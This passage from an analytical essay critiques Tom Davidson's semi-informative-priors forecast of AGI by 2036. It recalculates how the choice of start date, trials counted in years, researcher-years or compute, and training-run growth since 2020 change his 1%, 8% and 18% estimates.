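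Davidson also simulated a sequential model, in which researchers must finish one step before starting the next. This model gives an even lower chance of AGI in the early years. With ten steps, its yearly chance takes about fifty years to overtake the basic model's. After that, the two chances stay within a factor of about two of each other.

This agreement depends on the forecaster not knowing how many tasks remain. The models assume only that at least one task was unfinished in 2020, so AGI may have been one task away. If three independent tasks remained, each with a first-trial probability of 1/2 and 64 years of failure, the chance of finishing all three by 2036 would be (16/81)³, or 0.8%.

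The start date can matter a great deal here. Davidson mentions, but does not model, the possibility that people had been attempting the remaining tasks for only about five years. In that case, his formula gives each task a 16/22 chance and all three together a 38% chance. A first-trial probability of 1/2 exaggerates the contrast, but the forecast still rises from 0.5% to 8% with 1/17, the value he uses when AGI consists of ten tasks. Each step in a sequence should have its own start date, because nobody can fail at a step before it is possible to attempt it.

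One of Davidson's academic reviewers similarly argued that if AGI takes three breakthroughs, one would have to recalculate the parameters after each, and that the report gives such changes too little attention. Davidson's isolated forecaster cannot do this because the yearly bulletins contain no information about breakthroughs. This restriction keeps the method simple, but it also means using a single start date in place of a series of them.

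### Whether there was a first trial at all

One commenter on Epoch AI's guide rejected the framework itself, denying that AI research had any clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on the success of all later trials.

The exact start date has little effect on the estimate. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start ten years either way from 1956 gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of between 4.1% and 4.3%. Davidson mostly sets the first-trial probability by asking what chance of AGI would be reasonable over the first fifty or hundred years and working back, so nobody has to judge the chance of success in 1957 directly.

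The other half of the complaint is harder to answer, since it is plainly unrealistic to assume that every year from 1957 onward has the same unknown chance of success. Davidson replies that his formula can be treated as a probability distribution over how long AGI will take, without reference to trials. He expects that other reasonable distributions, with inputs chosen in the same way, would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two, though he calls his argument for this inconclusive. On this view, the start date is the zero point of the distribution. It still needs a justification, but it doesn't have to begin a period in which every year had the same chance.

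A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes counting the people interested in AGI timing instead of years, which would make the start date almost irrelevant because so few people were interested early on. It assumes that the number of interested people grows exponentially until AGI arrives, when interest ends. Half of all the people who will ever be interested then live within the last doubling. Someone who regards themselves as a random member of this group should therefore assign a 50% probability to AGI being no more than one doubling away.

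The conclusion is extreme. If the group grows by 11% a year, Davidson's preferred estimate for the growth of AI research, it doubles in under seven years, and the chance of AGI within sixteen years is about 81%. At the same growth rate, someone reasoning this way in 1990 would have put the chance of AGI by 2006 at the same 81%. Decades of failure don't lower the estimate as long as the growth continues. Like Gott's rule, the argument also leaves out everything known about how long difficult research projects take.

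## Start dates when trials are measured in researchers or computing power

With yearly trials, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 removes 44 failed trials. If each trial is instead a 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the largest amount of compute used on one AI system, the same 44 years contain many more trials because both quantities grew fast, so moving the start changes the forecast more.

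### Researcher-years

Davidson counts percentage increases in effort because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude that AGI will take. He supports this with a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the level of technology A depends on total researcher-years R as A = kRᵐ, where k and m are constants. Each 1% increase in R then raises A by a fixed percentage, and Davidson assumes that equal percentage increases in A have the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

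If a field grows at a constant rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year. Davidson sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get exactly the same forecasts as with yearly trials. For AI he assumes 11%, mainly from the growth in published papers, though his sources range from 3% to 21%. A year of AI research then counts as

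r = ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 ≈ 2.5

ordinary years. With a yearly first-trial probability of 1/300 and n years between the start date and the end of 2020, the earlier formula for AGI by 2036 becomes

16r / (299 + (n + 16)r).

This gives 8.0% for a 1956 start and 10.2% for a 2000 start, close to Davidson's 8% and 10%. For his high estimate, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 16% growth, so r is about 3.5.

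| Trial | First-trial probability (yearly) | Chance of no AGI by 2020, 1956 start | AGI by 2036, 1956 start | AGI by 2036, 2000 start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1/300 | 82% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Researcher-years, 11% growth | 1/300 | 65% | 8% | 10% |
| Calendar year | 1/100 | 61% | 8.9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years, 16% growth | 1/100 | 30% | 15% | 25% |

The third column shows why the last two columns differ. Someone using the inputs in the bottom row would have given AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2020. Its failure to arrive lowers their estimate a great deal, and starting the regime in 2000 removes most of that reduction. With the inputs in the top row, AGI was unlikely to arrive by 2020, so there is little reduction to remove.

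These results depend on the 4.3% benchmark. Individual research fields have grown at up to 8.6% a year. If 8.6% was the typical rate, AI's growth looks less unusual, and the central figure falls to 5.1% with a 1956 start. The same formula gives 5.9% with a 2000 start.

Davidson leaves his researcher-year estimates at 8% and 15% because he treats two effects as cancelling. A late start raises the estimates, while half a virtual success with a 1956 start lowers them to about 6% and 9%, and he gives these two possibilities roughly equal weight. But the choice of start date has little to do with the choice of how many virtual successes to assume. Someone who finds a late start convincing and prefers one virtual success should use 10% and 25%.

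### A start measured in operations

Trials measured in compute need a nonzero starting amount, because any increase from zero is an infinite percentage increase. Davidson's early start is the amount of compute that $1 would buy in 1956. Starting from $10 or $100 instead raises the forecast by only about one or two percentage points. By 2020, the largest training run was that of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ operations. Falling prices account for 11 of the orders of magnitude between the $1 start and GPT-3, and higher spending accounts for nearly seven more.

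His late start is 10²¹ operations. He supposes that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a brain, about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks, or roughly 10⁶ seconds, to find its faults. Multiplying the two gives 10²¹. The billion-dollar machine behind the 2000 start date could have done this many operations in two weeks, but under the compute rule the regime starts only when somebody uses that many to develop an AI system, which happened well after 2000. GPT-3 used about 300 times the threshold, so with this start the record of failure covers about 2.5 orders of magnitude instead of nearly 18.

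Davidson combines this start with what he calls the evolutionary anchor. It assigns a 50% chance to AGI by the time a training run reaches 10⁴¹ operations, Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computation that animal nervous systems performed over the whole of evolution. That is 20 orders of magnitude above the threshold. With one virtual success, after n orders of magnitude of failure, the chance of AGI within the next m is therefore approximately

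m / (20 + n + m).

The value of m depends on how large training runs become. Davidson assumes that compute will become 100 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, and that the most expensive run in 2036 will cost either $100 million or $100 billion. Those assumptions add 3.3 or 6.3 orders of magnitude to GPT-3's total. The formula gives 13% (3.3/25.8) with the lower spending and 22% (6.3/28.8) with the higher.

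If the count starts from $1 in 1956, with the same chance per order of magnitude, these forecasts fall to about 8% and 14%. On average, the late start raises the forecast from 11% to 17%. Davidson gives a similar rise, from 12% to 17%, but his 12% comes from a separate model, the lifetime anchor. That model starts in 1956 and assigns a 50% chance to AGI by 10²⁴ operations, about what a brain performs in its first thirty years.

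### The log-uniform model

Davidson thinks his framework is a poor fit for anyone who is confident that AGI will arrive before some endpoint, such as 10⁴¹ operations. For them he suggests a log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude between two limits the same probability. Davidson works through it in a footnote:

- There are 20 orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹. Setting aside a 20% chance that AGI needs more than 10⁴¹ leaves 80%, or 4% for each.
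- Training runs up to 2020 had ruled out 2.7 of them. (GPT-3's stated total makes it nearer 2.5, which hardly matters.) Spreading their share over the remaining possibilities raises 4% to about 4.5%.
- Another 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036 give 3.3 × 4.5%, or 15%. Another 6.3 give 28%.

The main text prints 29% for the second result.

In this model, each order of magnitude that passes without AGI raises the chance for each one that remains, because there are fewer left in which AGI could arrive. The starting point therefore matters much less. Moving the start down to 10¹¹ operations, while keeping the 80% chance of AGI by 10⁴¹, lowers the two forecasts only from 15% to 13% and from 28% to 25%. The same move lowers the evolutionary anchor's forecasts more, from 13% to 7% and from 22% to 13%, if its 50% chance by 10⁴¹ stays fixed.

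The 28% figure also appears in Davidson's summary table, as the compute forecast with a high first-trial probability and a late start. The table lists 22% for a high first-trial probability alone. Davidson explains in a footnote that the 22% already puts half its weight on a late start, so the six-point difference can't be read as the effect of the start date, the way it can in the rows for years and researcher-years. The 28% comes from switching to models that have a late start built in, and it matches the log-uniform result for high spending.

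### How the absence of AGI changes the weights

Davidson calls the initial weights on his rules a hyperprior. He updates them by multiplying each weight by the probability of no AGI by the end of 2020 under that rule, then rescaling the weights to add up to one.

He argues that skipping this step leads to contradictions. Suppose a button is equally likely to be dead or to make a sound on half of all presses. Someone who never revises those odds gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, and so gives the first three presses a 58% chance of producing at least one sound. But they also believe there is a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound.

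A rule with a late start counts few failures, so it gave a high probability to AGI not having been developed yet and gains weight relative to a rule with an early start. In the earlier example with yearly trials, equal weights on start dates of 1956 and 2000 became 42% and 58%. With researcher-years and the inputs for the high estimate, they become 34% and 66%, and the combined forecast is about 21%.

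Davidson shows the same pattern by pairing various rules with his central rule for yearly trials, giving each rule in a pair an initial weight of 50%. The weight on a researcher-year rule with 21% growth falls to 38% if it starts in 1956, but only to 48% if it starts in 2000. The weight on the evolutionary anchor rises to 55%.

This is correct probability theory, but it makes the initial weights on late starts very important, since the record barely changes them. Davidson says to set those weights without using the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020. That is hard to do for a threshold proposed in 2020, when everyone knows that earlier computers did not produce AGI. A forecaster in 1956 who thought AGI needed some minimum amount of compute would have had to consider many possible minimums, including some that nobody had reached by 2020. Rules with those higher thresholds would gain the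 most weight from the absence of AGI, and they would lower the forecast for 2036. Davidson's final estimates include nothing like this except the possibility that AGI can never be built.

### The weights behind 1%, 8% and 18%

Davidson's summary table gives the start date in the central case as 85% on 1956 and 15% on 2000. But according to his appendix of inputs and a footnote, the yearly and researcher-year rules all start in 1956 in that case, and the 15% is entirely the weight on the evolutionary anchor, which starts at 10²¹ operations. The 85% also includes the 10% weight on AGI being impossible, which has no start date. In the high case, the 80% he puts on late starts also includes a 10% weight on AGI being impossible.

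| Initial weight | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules starting in 1956 | 80% | 75% | 20% |
| Rules starting in 2000 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Evolutionary anchor, starting at 10²¹ operations | 0% | 15% | 20% |
| AGI impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2036 if every rule starts in 1956 | 1% | about 6% | about 11% |

The last row is recalculated from the appendix's inputs using the formulas above. With Davidson's own start dates, the same method gives 7.4% for the central case and 18% for the high case. He reports the central result as 7.3%, 7.5% and 8.0% in different places. The 18% depends on using 16% growth in researcher-years, the figure in his concluding table. The appendix lists 11%, which would give about 17%.

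Late starts therefore add a little over one percentage point to the central estimate and about seven to the high estimate. In the central case, that contribution depends entirely on a threshold that Davidson admits is speculative. He gives late starts half the weight among compute rules because he finds the two-week argument plausible if compute drives progress, and he gives them much less weight elsewhere.

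Davidson also reports that starting the yearly and researcher-year rules in 2000 would raise the central case's result only from 7.3% to 7.4%. That increase seems too small, because the researcher-year forecast alone rises from 8% to 10%. The recalculation gives a rise from 7.4% to 8.1%.

### Training runs since 2020

In his central case, Davidson assumes that the most expensive training run in 2036 will cost $1 billion, which, with the hundredfold fall in prices, implies a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Training runs are already approaching that size. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is more than Davidson's low-spending assumption implies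 for 2036, and at fivefold growth a run would reach his central figure in a little over a year.

Spending on a single training run is still below Davidson's $1 billion. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. But $1 billion is now a modest sum for a leading company. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing from July to September 2026, though this covers all the company's work, not a single training run. Hardware for larger runs is also coming. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives that figure per month and expects one Microsoft site to manage more than 225 a month by the end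 of 2027.

Under the compute rules, this growth lowers the forecast if it has not produced AGI. Suppose we judge that AGI did not exist when the largest run reached 10²⁷ operations. The evolutionary anchor then includes six orders of magnitude of failed trials, and Davidson's central assumption leaves only 0.8 more before the end of 2036. The anchor's forecast falls from 16% to 0.8/26.8, or 3%. Assuming a $100 billion run by 2036, it falls from 22% to 10%. For anyone using the rule today, replacing the 2021 spending assumptions is therefore a higher priority than adjusting the start date.

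Davidson lowers his estimate from 8.0% to 4.6% if there is no AGI by the end of 2025. This adjustment also relies on the compute growth he forecast in 2021. Using Grok 4's compute instead, and keeping $1 billion as the figure for 2036, gives about 3%.

None of these numbers is a sensible forecast for late 2026, because they don't account for the large amount of skilled work that AI systems now do but couldn't do in 2020. Sarma and colleagues list developments that should make planners revise long timelines, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. The yearly bulletin would include neither. Davidson concedes a related fault in his researcher-year rules, which don't account for people joining a field partly because earlier work in it went well. Investors likewise pay for bigger training runs partly because the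 previous ones produced something useful. The isolated forecaster sees only a larger run and no AGI and becomes more doubtful, while someone who had used the resulting systems would have good reason to expect AGI sooner.
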